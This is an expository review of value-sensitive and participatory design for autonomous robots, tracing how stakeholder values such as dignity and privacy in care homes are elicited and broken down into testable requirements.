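# Value-sensitive and participatory design of autonomous robots: how stakeholder input becomes technical requirements

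## Values, norms and requirements in robot design

Value-sensitive design and participatory design are two approaches to building technology around what matters to the people it affects. Participatory design began in Scandinavian factories in the 1970s, and value-sensitive design followed in the 1990s. Both developed around computer systems, and designers have since applied them to autonomous robots, which sense their surroundings and choose their actions without a person directing each step. Such robots deliver medicines, vacuum floors and remind older people of appointments. The people around them can say what they care about, but engineers need more exact requirements to build and test a robot.

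Suppose a care home plans to buy a mobile robot that watches for falls, and its residents tell the designers that they want dignity. That request doesn't settle where an engineer should point the robot's camera, when it should record or who should see the pictures. Turning the camera away from anyone undressing protects a resident's modesty, but the robot may then miss a fall. A designer could also appeal to dignity as a reason never to turn the camera away, because the robot would catch more falls and lying on a bathroom floor until morning is undignified too.

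Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, asked caregivers and medical staff about a case in which Mr A leaves the bathroom door open so that a care robot can monitor him, but does not want it to watch him undress. According to Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, medical staff worried about the effect of filming on his dignity and wanted the robot to respect a request to stop. Caregivers saw observation as part of their duty, even at some expense to his dignity and autonomy. The developers responded with software that analyses the movement of a person's joints in the camera images, so that the robot need not store the images. This does not meet Mr A's request not to be watched while undressing.

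### From a value to a specification

Five terms separate the things that the engineer and the residents might mean.

| Term | Meaning | In the camera case |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | Anyone who uses a robot (direct), or whom it affects without their using it (indirect) | A resident whom the robot monitors; a daughter who passes it on a visit |
| Value | Something people hold to be important | Dignity |
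| Norm | An instruction to do or not do something in a given context, which enough members of a community follow and expect of each other | Do not look at someone who is undressing |
| Requirement | A statement of what the robot must do or be, precise enough to test | Within one second of detecting that a person is undressing, the robot turns its camera away |
| Specification | The full set of requirements to which a team builds and checks the robot | The camera requirement, plus those for fall detection, alarms, speed, data storage and everything else |

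Here, "value" means "what a person or group of people consider important in life", the definition Friedman, Kahn and Borning give in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. Their examples include morning tea, clean air, friendship and good science. In *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017) give a later definition that adds a focus on ethics and morality.

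Norms are narrower than values. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, count an instruction as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand that others follow it too. Putting milk in coffee is therefore only a common preference, while queuing for coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Norms are also tied to particular contexts, whereas a value such as dignity applies across many. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene.

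The same authors sketch how a robot might represent this. They write a norm as D(A, C), where A is an action, C is a context and D is a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). Looking at a resident might score close to 0 while she undresses and close to 1 once she has fallen. Because the score for the same action depends on the context, the robot has to identify which context it is in.

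*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) describes how designers can draw the steps from values through norms to requirements as a "values hierarchy", and states that the relation between the levels is not deductive. People who share a value can want different norms. Zhong and Schmiedel found this in a nursing home, where they studied a planned robot that would fetch residents and walk them to therapy. One resident was content for the robot to knock, come in and briefly explain why it was there. Another said it should not enter without permission. Both were protecting their privacy, but an engineer would have to program two different behaviours, and for the second would also have to decide what the robot does when nobody answers.

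Even suggestions that sound technical may not be specific enough to serve as requirements. In *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) recommend blurring camera views where detail is unnecessary, storing summaries instead of raw data, and adding visible indicators of what the robot senses and who can see it. These recommendations are much more concrete than "dignity", but a tester would still need to know how blurred a view has to be, and perhaps who must be unable to recognise the person in it.

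### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design asks designers to account for human values throughout technical work, rather than checking for harm after the product is built. The laboratory that developed it dates it to the 1990s on its page *About VSD*. The method combines three kinds of investigation, and designers go back and forth between them.

A conceptual investigation works out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. For the care home, this includes asking whether dignity means not being seen, not being recorded, or being able to tell the robot to leave. An empirical investigation studies people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, and can compare what they say with what they do. A technical investigation focuses on the technology itself, either examining which values an existing mechanism supports or hinders, or designing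 a new mechanism. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, some office video systems show a blurred view of a colleague's room and others a clear one, and each strikes a different balance between the colleague's privacy and the group's wish to know who is in.

One of their own projects shows how the investigations change the question. The researchers put a large screen in an office and fed it live video of the plaza outside, to learn whether a view of nature on a screen would benefit workers as much as a window. The office workers were the direct stakeholders. While working out who else the display affected, the team realised that people crossing the plaza were being shown without knowing it. They surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about the cameras, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would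 watch.

Results can also change how designers define a value. In a project on web browsers, Friedman's team started with a definition of informed consent and built tools that let users see and manage cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor. Their trials showed that if a browser asks for consent too often, people agree or refuse without paying attention. The team therefore added "minimal distraction" to its definition of informed consent. A robot that asked permission every time it used its camera would probably have the same problem.

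Value-sensitive design does not treat designers as neutral. Friedman, Hendry and Borning ask them to be open about their own values and about any values the project has committed to supporting. They also ask designers to justify both including a group and leaving one out.

### Participatory design

Participatory design started from a dispute over power. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began its own research into the computer systems that companies used to plan and control factory work. In *Participatory Design*, Kuhn and Winograd (1996) identify the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, a co-developer of the programming language SIMULA, as a central collaborator. According to *News from Nowhere*, Stewart-Halevy's history of the movement, the name "participatory design" came later.

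Ehn gives a participant's account in *Scandinavian Design*. The Norwegian project at first followed an ordinary research plan, in which researchers would investigate and local unions at four workplaces would serve as reference groups. Union members could not apply the findings to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems, and the researchers assisted them. One result was a 1975 national agreement that required management to inform employees' representatives about new computer systems early, in language that nonspecialists could understand.

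Having representatives in a design project did not always give workers influence over the design. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, management was introducing a planning system that would split repairs into steps as small as crawling into position or removing a cotter pin. Each of management's project groups had at least one union representative. Ehn reports that the union's chances of influencing the design were "more or less illusory", because the groups discussed technical details and never reached the question of who should plan the work. In 1976 the union set up its own group of 14, with researchers to help it. The group concluded that the system had to stop until the union and management had an agreement on its design and use. Management officially accepted this, and repair workers then drew up a plan in which teams organised their own work.

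Ehn offers two arguments for participation. The political one is that each person has a "right to participate equally in decisions concerning his or her life", at work as elsewhere. The practical one is that skilled workers know things that designers do not, so their participation improves the product. A later project with graphic workers is relevant to the practical argument. The designers made no progress with data-flow diagrams, but mock-ups let the workers show their craft by laying out pages. Ehn was one of the researchers and says openly that they chose the workers' side, so the account is not disinterested, but it does record disappointments. The early projects had less impact than their initiators hoped, and Swedish law left the final decision with the employer when negotiations failed.

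### For people or with them

A team can do value-sensitive design without giving the people affected a part in its decisions. It may interview residents at length and then decide by itself where the camera points. It may not even meet them. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study that worked out the values for a hospital robot by conceptual analysis alone. Participatory design has to involve stakeholders in the design itself. *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots* (2022) describes them as designers who contribute more than a list of values for professional developers to honour. In the care home, residents would help choose the camera's position and have some real chance of refusing it.

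Value-sensitive and participatory design overlap in practice, since value-sensitive projects have borrowed participatory methods. A team can use both, and each covers a weakness in the other. Residents in a workshop can speak for themselves but not for everyone who will visit the home. Designers can at least identify those visitors through a stakeholder analysis. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, all three relatives disliked the idea of the robot having access to information about residents' families, although none of them would use the robot. However, a stakeholder analysis does not let stakeholders take part in the decision, so the designers still judge how much the relatives' objection should count.

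### Values without consultation

Designers build values into a robot even when they consult no one. In *Robots in society, society in robots* (2010), Selma Šabanović argues that robots and society shape each other. Šabanović interviewed 40 robotics researchers in Japan and the United States between 2005 and 2007 and found that the dominant view was of a one-way process in which engineers advance the technology and society accepts it and adapts. For example, a Toyota representative noted that a robot has trouble telling a restroom door from a refrigerator door, and proposed adapting the home to the robot by putting electronic tags on doors.

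Šabanović argues that robot designers and society influence each other. Designers build their assumptions about social life into a robot, and people interpret it in their own way and change their habits. Studies of the Roomba vacuum cleaner found that teenagers and men who had not previously helped with the cleaning began to do so once the robot arrived. People's behaviour can also contradict designers' assumptions. When researchers took a robot called GRACE to a conference to play a game with passers-by, they learned that people preferred to approach it in groups rather than one at a time. Šabanović concludes that users should be involved early, because by the time a prototype reaches them the team has already spent its money and settled its internal arguments. The quotations from researchers are about twenty years old and illustrate an outlook without measuring how many held it, but the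 case for early involvement depends little on either limitation.

Cheon and Su, in *Integrating Roboticist Values into a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2016), analysed 27 interviews with pioneers of humanoid robotics, drawn from an oral-history collection of more than 90. The interviewers had asked about motives, definitions and the future of the field. The roboticists said very little about values or ethics. They mentioned safety far more than any other value, and usually meant that the robot should not physically injure its user. They gave less attention to reliability, transparency and human dignity.

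Cheon and Su link this narrow range to the roboticists' careers. Seventeen of the 27 had not set out to work on robots. Ten of them got there by chance, through an adviser or a new project, and seven gradually widened their research to include robots. Most came from engineering, with specialities such as image processing or automation. Many valued humanoids as a way to test theories of human movement or intelligence.

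Failing to mention a value in an interview is weak evidence that someone doesn't hold it, and Cheon and Su acknowledge that an oral history may miss personal convictions. They also did not trace any particular robot's features to its builder's beliefs. Their findings support a more modest worry, that a team left to itself will attend to collisions and may never discuss dignity. The robot will still have settings that affect dignity, such as the height, field of view and recording mode of the care-home camera. Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in web browsers. A newly installed browser in 1999 accepted every cookie without informing the user, as in 1995.

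### What autonomy adds

Most of the argument about where a fixed camera points ends when it is installed, but a mobile robot must determine where to point its camera every time it turns. It does so in what Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call extreme environments for human–robot interaction, where staff move equipment and chairs, lighting varies and routines differ from shift to shift. The residents may have agreed on what the robot should do in the bathroom, but it can still encounter situations that no stakeholder has discussed, such as a confused man undressing in the corridor or a nurse examining someone behind a half-drawn curtain.

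To apply the right norm, a robot must recognise its context, which for Malle and colleagues includes the room, the time, the kind of event, who is present and in what role. They suggest limiting a robot to a domain such as a nursing home, where designers can list the likely contexts and the signs of each. The robot will still meet some situations that designers did not foresee, and it will do something in them anyway. Stakeholders therefore need to provide more than judgements about familiar situations. Their reasons may help designers extend a norm to a new case, and stakeholders can also say what the robot should do when it is unsure, such as turn away and call a member of staff.

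Another response is to keep people involved after the first workshops. *LEADOR* (2021), a method for social robots, extends participatory design to the robot's autonomous behaviour. Stakeholders help create this behaviour using data from real interactions, for example by teaching the robot in the place where it works, and then help evaluate it there.

The process starts with eliciting values and norms from stakeholders. Designers turn these into requirements, sometimes by first expressing them as SLEEC rules (machine-checkable conditional rules for social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms), and engineers build the robot to the resulting specification. At each step, people must interpret what the stakeholders meant, and the robot's behaviour depends on all these interpretations.

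## Choosing participants and finding out what they value

A design team has to decide who the stakeholders are before it can ask them anything, and that decision is already an interpretation. Zhong and Schmiedel made it before recruiting participants for their nursing-home robot, which would fetch residents and walk them to therapy. They counted residents, caregivers and therapists as direct stakeholders. The indirect stakeholders were relatives, who might worry about safety, and other staff, who would have the robot in their workplace. The researchers then recruited 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

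Researchers can know which groups they want to consult and still have trouble reaching their members. Zhong and Schmiedel invited residents and bystanders directly, but a contact person at the home found everyone else and so influenced which caregivers and relatives they met. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) describes a method for designing robots with older adults in the place where they live. The researchers wanted to interview caregivers who had already seen the robot with residents, but staffing problems at the facility made this impossible. Instead, they explained the project to caregivers and asked what they knew about the robot, including anything they had heard from residents or colleagues. The staff shortages that often lead care homes to consider robots also make staff hard to consult.

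### Scoring kinds of expertise

Most teams choose participants from scratch for each project. *Stakeholder Selection Framework for Participatory Design of Social Robots*, a master's thesis by Yalçın (2025), proposes one selection procedure for any social robot. It adapts quality function deployment, which Zallio traces to Japan around 1965. Engineers use this technique to turn users' needs into measurable product features, by scoring in a matrix how strongly each feature relates to each need. Yalçın keeps the needs but replaces the product features with kinds of people, so the matrix shows whom to consult.

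The user describes the robot along ten dimensions, which include its appearance, how independently it acts, how close it comes to people and how long it stays with them. Each dimension has five possible settings. The user picks one and gives it a weight, W, of up to 5. Designers then rate how strongly each kind of stakeholder relates to that setting. The rating, R, is 0 for no relationship, 1 for a weak one, 3 for a moderate one and 9 for a strong one. A stakeholder's total is

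W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + W₁₀R₁₀

and the threshold for inclusion is 50, out of a possible 450. Suppose psychologists have a strong link to the robot's interactivity, which has a weight of 5, and a moderate link to its adaptability, which has a weight of 3. They score 45 + 9 = 54 and join the project. The designers then check a second table, which rates pairs of stakeholders from +2 (choosing one requires choosing the other) to −2 (choosing one rules the other out), and add or remove people accordingly.

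People with a stake in many features are more likely to reach the threshold of 50. Someone with a strong link to only one feature scores at most 45 and is excluded, however much that feature matters to them. The relatives in the nursing home, whose main objection concerned information about their families, could easily fall below the threshold. Yalçın defends the threshold with the example of a stakeholder who has moderate links to four fairly important dimensions. Yalçın presents this stakeholder's score of 42 as close to the threshold, but they would still be excluded.

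Yalçın tried the procedure on four published projects and compared the resulting lists with the people who had taken part. One project was TOOMAS, a robot that guides shoppers around home-improvement stores, which its developers had evaluated in three field studies with 343 participants. The procedure's list included ethicists, psychologists and entertainment professionals, but no customers. Yalçın justifies each addition but doesn't explain why customers are missing. This is probably because the matrix selects for expertise, and shoppers have none in the professional sense.

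The second table also leaves a lot to judgement. For a robot in the home of a man with limited mobility, Yalçın kept caregivers and removed "daily assistants" as redundant, but did the reverse for a hospital robot. The thesis treats overlap with the original projects as validation and extra professions as an improvement on them, so it is hard to see what result would have counted against the method. The matrix can still remind a team of professions it had forgotten, and ethicists came up in all four cases. But the team would have to add the people who will live with the robot and those it affects in only one respect.

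### Interviews and value cards

Interviews give participants time to explain what they mean. Zhong and Schmiedel's interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered six of the robot's tasks, from receiving its assignment to handing the resident over at the therapy room. For each task, the interviewers began with open questions about what mattered, both under current practice and with a robot. They then showed the participant 14 cards, each with a value and its definition, and asked which three were most important and why.

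Participants chose every card at least once, but the researchers ended up with 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. These eight included collaboration, efficiency and individuality, which meant attention to a person's own needs and preferences. Individuality was the second most frequently mentioned value, and a team that had only counted cards would have missed it. Its rank partly reflects the researchers' interpretation, because they also recorded individuality when participants linked the "curiosity" card to the idea that the robot should chat about a resident's life.

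The explanations also showed disagreements that the cards alone did not, because people who understood respect differently could have picked the same card. Residents associated respect with being free to make their own decisions. Two relatives thought the robot could show some authority and still be respectful, provided it was polite, because residents might not follow it otherwise.

When the robot does not exist yet, interviewees have to imagine how they would react to it, and they may be wrong. In one-to-one interviews, participants also cannot respond to each other.

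### Workshops, with and without a robot

Zhong and Schmiedel therefore held two 90-minute focus groups. In one, caregivers, therapists and a bystander discussed benefits and difficulties. In the other, three residents watched a real robot act out possible interactions and talked about their reactions, with a caregiver present. The caregiver may have put the residents at ease, but may also have made it harder for them to say that they wanted less supervision.

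Showing people a robot gives them something definite to react to, as do the workshops, role-playing and simple prototypes that *LEADOR* starts with. But seeing a robot can also narrow what people imagine. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (2025) includes the guide for a focus group on robots for university students with disabilities. The session opens with a demonstration of QT, a small humanoid robot, followed by questions about what role a robot should have, what it should look like, which languages it should speak and what would make people trust it. Participants who have just seen QT may well suggest improvements to it, even if a different machine, or none, would suit them better.

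*Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop held without a robot. Eight people took part, most of them academic researchers who develop or study technology for mental healthcare. They read a story about Tim, a socially anxious PhD student who rehearses job interviews and conference questions with a robot. In two groups of four, they wrote risks, benefits and design ideas on sticky notes. Each person then had four marks to distribute among the ideas, and each group discussed the results and presented its favourites. The workshop took about 70 minutes.

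One group wanted the robot to take on different personalities and simulate a group of people, so that users could practise with realistic triggers for their anxiety. The other wanted a programme of exposure exercises that adapts to the user, and argued that the robot should teach specific skills instead of monitoring people. Both groups worried about what would happen outside the sessions. The highest-rated risks included addiction, acting less naturally around other people, and the possibility that the robot would not be a solution.

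The researchers then translated these notes into values, a step that can change their meaning a good deal. "Shame" became emotional comfort, and "Repetition; Addiction" became technological independence. The note "Is robot feedback even good?" became two values, meaningful feedback and acceptance, but the person who wrote it may have doubted that a robot should give feedback at all. An engineer who received only the word "acceptance" would not know about that possible doubt.

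The ranking is also ambiguous, because participants could give their marks either to ideas they found important or to ideas they found inspiring for further research. A researcher might rank ideas very differently by those two criteria. Above all, nobody took part as a person with social anxiety, so although the workshop used participatory design techniques, it produced experts' views of what other people need. Poprcova and colleagues acknowledge that such people were missing and plan to include them next.

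### Canvases

A canvas is a worksheet with a box for each question the designers want people to consider. *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots* describes one on which co-designers consider six ethical problems a robot could cause and then suggest solutions. The boxes cover physical safety, data security, transparency, equality between users, users' emotions, and the behaviour the robot reinforces. Each person fills in their own sheet, so quiet participants can record their views as fully as talkative ones.

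Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues used this canvas in three workshops on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing (*Who Owns The Robot?*, 2025). They chose three communities that have had little say in robot development: six visitors to a science festival, 12 people at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with one of two robots, then had an interview of about ten minutes. The other groups watched a video and had a discussion of about 40 minutes. Everyone filled in a canvas.

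The researchers drew four questions from the canvases and their own notes: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why it should be a robot. Participants were more worried about emotional than physical safety, for instance that a child might become attached to something that cannot return affection. One asked why robots are always white. Another pointed out that the price would determine whom the robot helped. Of the festival visitors who had met the robots, one liked the smaller robot's cute face, while another found the larger one masculine and felt that it looked down on her.

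Participants' concerns about who owns the robot are especially relevant to a design team because no change to the robot's behaviour would resolve them. The history and philosophy group would not use a wellbeing robot if their employer had access to the data. They expected to feel watched and feared having to "perform a type of wellness" to please the company. They thought a healthcare provider's robot might be different. A team that asked only how the robot should talk and move would have missed these concerns.

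The canvas's six topics do not include why anyone needs a robot, and a worksheet about a robot's ethical problems tends to imply that there will be one. Participants raised the question anyway, and the history and philosophy group was the most critical. This is a good reason to follow a canvas with a discussion. To let people speak freely, Axelsson and colleagues did not record their discussions, so the evidence from them depends on what the researchers wrote down.

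The three communities may be under-represented in robotics, but the researchers met all three at events at the University of Cambridge, and everyone in the history and philosophy group had a postgraduate degree. One argument for wellbeing robots is that they could reach people who have trouble getting support, but the workshops cannot show what those people would want. It is also impossible to tell how many of them were among the festival visitors, because the researchers followed their ethics committee's advice and collected no demographic details there.

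### Value checklists

A checklist takes fewer resources than a workshop because designers can use it by themselves. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) built one for human–robot interaction (HRI), the HRI Value Compass. They searched for research on social robots in healthcare, education and private homes and selected 43 papers from 734 candidates. They extracted 235 passages about values from these papers and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values.

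They then showed the list to experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology, who changed it considerably. The experts replaced "honour" with dignity and equality with equity. They preferred equity because a robot may have to treat people differently to serve them equally well. They also separated agency (the physical freedom to act) from autonomy (the freedom to think and decide without outside influence). The final list has 26 topics under eight values: agency, connectedness, privacy, autonomy, equity, dignity, virtue and welfare. Many topics come in opposed pairs. Under connectedness, for example, a robot can bring people together as a "social enabler" or replace human company as a "social substitute".

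The web version starts with questions about the robot's users, setting and purpose, then takes the designer through the 26 topics, each with a definition, some questions and links to the relevant papers. In a pilot, 20 people with experience of human–robot interaction, half of them bachelor's or master's students, applied it to two fictional scenarios each. On average they agreed that it had helped them find values they would otherwise have missed (4.05 out of 5), but they were less sure that they would use it in their own studies (2.90). They rated the mental demand at almost 70 out of 100, and another 26 recruits never finished. Nobody did the same exercise without the tool, so the pilot doesn't show whether people identified more values with it.

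The Compass omits competence, the value that Zhong and Schmiedel's participants mentioned most in the nursing-home interviews. It also omits calmness, collaboration and efficiency. Caregivers wanted a robot that would tell them when a resident was unwell and let them help when it got stuck. All the groups stressed calmness, because a fright could make a frail person fall. Abbo and colleagues worked from published research, almost all of it Western, and from ethicists' opinions, and they say that future work should involve users and caregivers. In the meantime, the Compass is most useful for preparing questions, such as whether a resident might find a robot's help degrading, but it cannot answer them on the resident's behalf.

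### Group deliberation

Interviews and canvases record what people think when asked. In a deliberation, participants give a judgement, discuss it with people who hold different views, and then judge again. Verdiesen and Dignum (2023), in *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, used this method with two panels of experts from military operations, foreign policy, non-governmental organisations and industry. In their scenario, an autonomous weapon system detects a possible threat to soldiers clearing a road. The options included using the system only for early warning, requiring the commander's permission before it fires, and letting it engage automatically.

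Participants listed an advantage and a disadvantage of each option and ranked the options by acceptability. They ranked them again after the discussion, and two options swapped places. Using the system only for early warning was the most acceptable and most trusted option.

Verdiesen and Dignum found that participants' backgrounds influenced their answers and rankings. In one option, the system used facial recognition to identify three people as armed opponents and reported 99% confidence. An expert in computer vision thought 99% was not reliable enough, but military participants without that expertise took the figure as a sign of greater reliability. They also judged the scenario by their rules of engagement and by whether the people showed hostile intent. Another participant was uncomfortable with the image recognition itself and raised privacy concerns.

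A team can therefore change its results by changing its panel. A panel of only soldiers would see the confidence figure as a reason to trust the system, while a panel of only computer scientists might see it as a reason not to. The study observed small panels and did not vary their membership systematically, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. All the panelists were experts, and civilians living beside that road might have produced a different ranking.

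Consulting stakeholders separately is sometimes better than bringing them together. *Situated Participatory Design* consults caregivers and other experts separately from the older adults, partly to deal with sensitive disagreements. For example, a nutritionist may want a robot to deliver less sugar to a resident who wants sweet snacks, and the resident has to get along with the staff afterwards. Separate sessions let the researchers raise the issue with each side without creating tension between them, but neither side then has to answer the other directly.

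### What the engineer receives

This work may produce a list of values, a ranking, a set of preferences or a scenario. In *Integrating the perspectives of relevant stakeholders into the development*, Horstmannshoff, Jahn and Müller (2025) turned an analysis of stakeholders' needs into scenarios for a nursing-home service robot. A scenario at least shows when things happen and who is there, but it describes only one course of events, and an engineer must also provide for other possible ones.

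Zhong and Schmiedel's study is one of the more detailed, so it is a fair test of what elicitation can achieve. An engineer taking over the project at this point would have the following.

| What the study provides | Example | What the engineer still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A list of values | 22 values, each with a short definition | A way to test whether the robot respects any of them |
| A ranking | Competence comes first by number of mentions and humour comes last | How much of one value to give up for another |
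| Preferences about behaviour | When overtaking a resident in the corridor, the robot should pass on the left, adjust its speed and give a signal | The distance, the speed, the kind of signal, and what to do if the corridor is too narrow |
| A priority that the groups share | The resident may refuse therapy, but staff, therapists, relatives and bystanders want the robot to encourage them first | How often to try, and what counts as a refusal |
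| An open disagreement | Some residents want to return from therapy alone; caregivers worry that they will have an accident | Which residents may do so, and who decides |

The engineer could do real harm by using the ranking as a set of weights. Participants mentioned autonomy much less often than safety. Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that this is because safety matters in all six tasks, whereas autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy. All the groups put the resident's decision first in that situation, but a robot that weighted values by number of mentions would give it little weight.

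The shared priority also doesn't fully specify what a robot should do. One therapist said that staff always try to motivate a resident at least twice, then judge whether another sentence or two might help. The therapist doubted that a robot could recognise the nuances. An engineer can easily program two attempts, but the skill lies in knowing when to stop, and the interviews describe that skill without identifying cues a robot could detect.

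Residents and caregivers also differed on what the robot may pass on. One resident wanted to be sure that anything told to the robot would stay confidential. Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for residents' physical and psychological condition. If a resident tells the robot on the way to therapy that she has been feeling hopeless, the engineer has conflicting instructions about whether the robot should tell her caregivers.

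### Risks to participants

Taking part also carries risks for participants. *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots* groups these under harm, exploitation and agency, with examples from a project on robots that would help prevent sexual violence by mediating between partners and helping ensure that both consent. Survivors who help design such a robot may have to relive an assault, and the memories may become more vivid as the robot takes shape. Robots also take a long time to develop, and while researchers benefit professionally from that work, participants may not be able to foresee how hard it will be on them emotionally or whether they will gain anything.

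In *Ethical Participatory Design of Social Robots Through Co-Construction of Participatory Design Protocols*, Datey, Soper and colleagues (2023) looked for safeguards by asking stakeholders to write the rules for taking part before any work on the robot began. The 19 participants included women and LGBTQ+ people, who are at greater risk of sexual violence, as well as researchers and people who provide services to victims. Four women who had experienced sexual violence chose to meet the study team together, at a secluded restaurant table, for mutual support. In the first round, each participant worked on the part of the process that concerned them most. The study team sorted the ideas into options, and participants chose among them in the second round.

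Much of the resulting protocol deals with emotional harm. Participants should have access to therapy for as long as the robot is in development, because a single free session could leave someone worse off. They should have a button to skip a question, so that they don't have to say aloud that it upsets them. They should be able to choose whether to meet online or in person, and whether to work alone or in a group of no more than four or five. The protocol would include heterosexual men, but in separate sessions. When a prototype is ready, people could watch actors use it instead of trying it themselves.

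Participants should receive $20 to $40 an hour for their work, along with food and recognition such as a certificate. Academic participants should also have the chance to become co-authors. The consent form should describe the best and worst possible outcomes of taking part and explain how to withdraw.

These are sensible measures, and most of them would suit a care home as well. But Datey and colleagues set out to show that stakeholders can write such a protocol, not that the protocol prevents harm. Separate sessions protect people from others who might make them uncomfortable, but they also rule out the kind of exchange that changed minds on the weapons panels. The preparation also took almost 17 hours of sessions, which adds work for the people the rules are meant to protect.

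Steering by researchers is harder to guard against, because participants may not notice it. In the social anxiety workshop, the story about Tim already described a robot that gave feedback and adapted to his anxiety. In the story, Tim said he felt safe with the robot, and he worried that people would notice his rehearsed behaviour. The participants' notes then listed safety as a benefit, unnatural behaviour as a risk and an adaptive programme as a design idea. They might have thought of all this without the story, but we can't tell from the study. To avoid this kind of steering, Abbo and colleagues removed any references to moral values from the scenarios they wrote for their experts.

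Datey and colleagues' protocol would also begin with examples from the researchers, such as a robot that reminds someone to ask before touching another person. Participants would then write their own scenarios. People who have never met a social robot probably need some examples, but this one already reflects a view of how partners should obtain consent, and *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots* warns researchers against imposing such a view. Researchers would leave participants more room to disagree if they offered several conflicting examples, including one without a robot.

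## Breaking a value down into design requirements

Elicitation produces values, rankings and opinions that a tester cannot check. Designers often turn these into requirements with a values hierarchy, a diagram that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed in 2013. It has values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom, and designers can split any layer into sublayers. Each lower item specifies what the item above it means in a particular setting, and the higher item explains what the lower one is for.

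Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, distinguishes conceptualising a value from specifying it. Conceptualising privacy means explaining what the word means, largely independently of any product, while specifying it means working out what is needed to protect privacy in a particular product and place. Designers usually need a conception first, and the literature offers at least three for personal information. Privacy can mean secrecy (others do not know the information), control (people decide what to share, with whom and why) or contextual integrity (information goes only where people find it appropriate, so a doctor may see medical data that an employer may not).

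### Two ways to protect privacy from a camera

In this example, a woman lives alone with a robot that fetches things and uses its camera to watch for falls. Her daughter visits at weekends and a cleaner comes on Tuesdays. The woman tells the designers that she wants privacy. The table breaks privacy down into design requirements in two ways, one based on secrecy and the other on control. The numbers are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own.

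| Layer | Privacy as secrecy | Privacy as control |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Do not let anyone else learn what the camera sees | Let the people in view decide whether the robot records them and who gets the recording |
| Requirement | During a 24-hour test with two staged falls, the robot sends no image over the network | A new robot records nothing until its user turns recording on |
| Requirement | The robot erases each image within five seconds of taking it | With the television on, the robot stops recording within one second of hearing "stop" in at least 95 of 100 trials |
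| Requirement | A fall alarm contains only the time and the room | Within ten minutes of a request, the robot deletes a recording and any copy on the maker's servers |

Both columns are reasonable, and a tester could check all six requirements, but the two columns produce different robots. After a fall, the second robot can send the daughter a picture if her mother has agreed to it, while the first can't send one even if the mother wants it to. But the second robot has to keep a record of people's choices, as van de Poel points out for a health app designed around control. It also has to recognise the cleaner to apply the cleaner's choice, so it may collect information that the first robot never needs. A team that preferred contextual integrity might build a third robot, which sends fall alarms to the daughter and the doctor but never to an insurer.

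None of these teams has made a logical mistake, because the requirements don't follow deductively from the value. Someone can value privacy and still reject every requirement in the secrecy column. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, observe that people often overlook how much the requirements depend on the conception of the value. Designers can also combine conceptions. In an example from *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, privacy implies informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent then becomes an explicit opt-in, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them.

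### What makes one breakdown better supported

Designers can test a breakdown by reading it upwards and asking what each item is for. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* lists four possible answers from van de Poel. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible without contributing directly, or the removal of an obstacle to the higher one.

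Erasing images is a means to secrecy and works even if nobody in the house knows about it. A light that shows when the robot is recording only makes control possible, because a visiting cleaner still has to know what the light means and feel able to object. Designers who have written down how each requirement serves its value can see that the light needs another feature alongside it, such as a stop command that visitors can use. Tracing a requirement back to its value also helps when the requirement names a particular technique. If homomorphic encryption proves too slow for live video, an engineer who knows it was there for confidentiality can look for another way to keep the video confidential.

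Another test is to imagine a robot that meets every requirement and still violates the value. Mr A had asked for control over when the robot watched him. The developers avoided storing images, which serves secrecy, but a robot could pass every secrecy test without giving him that control.

For someone like Mr A, the control column is therefore better supported. It also has some legal backing in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, often expresses privacy through informed consent, as van de Poel notes. If the woman's main fear is that strangers will get hold of pictures of her, the case for secrecy is stronger. The designers can ask her and check her answer with a prototype, which van de Poel recommends for testing whether a design embeds the intended value. They should also ask the cleaner, who might be happy with the first robot but dislike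 having to negotiate with the second.

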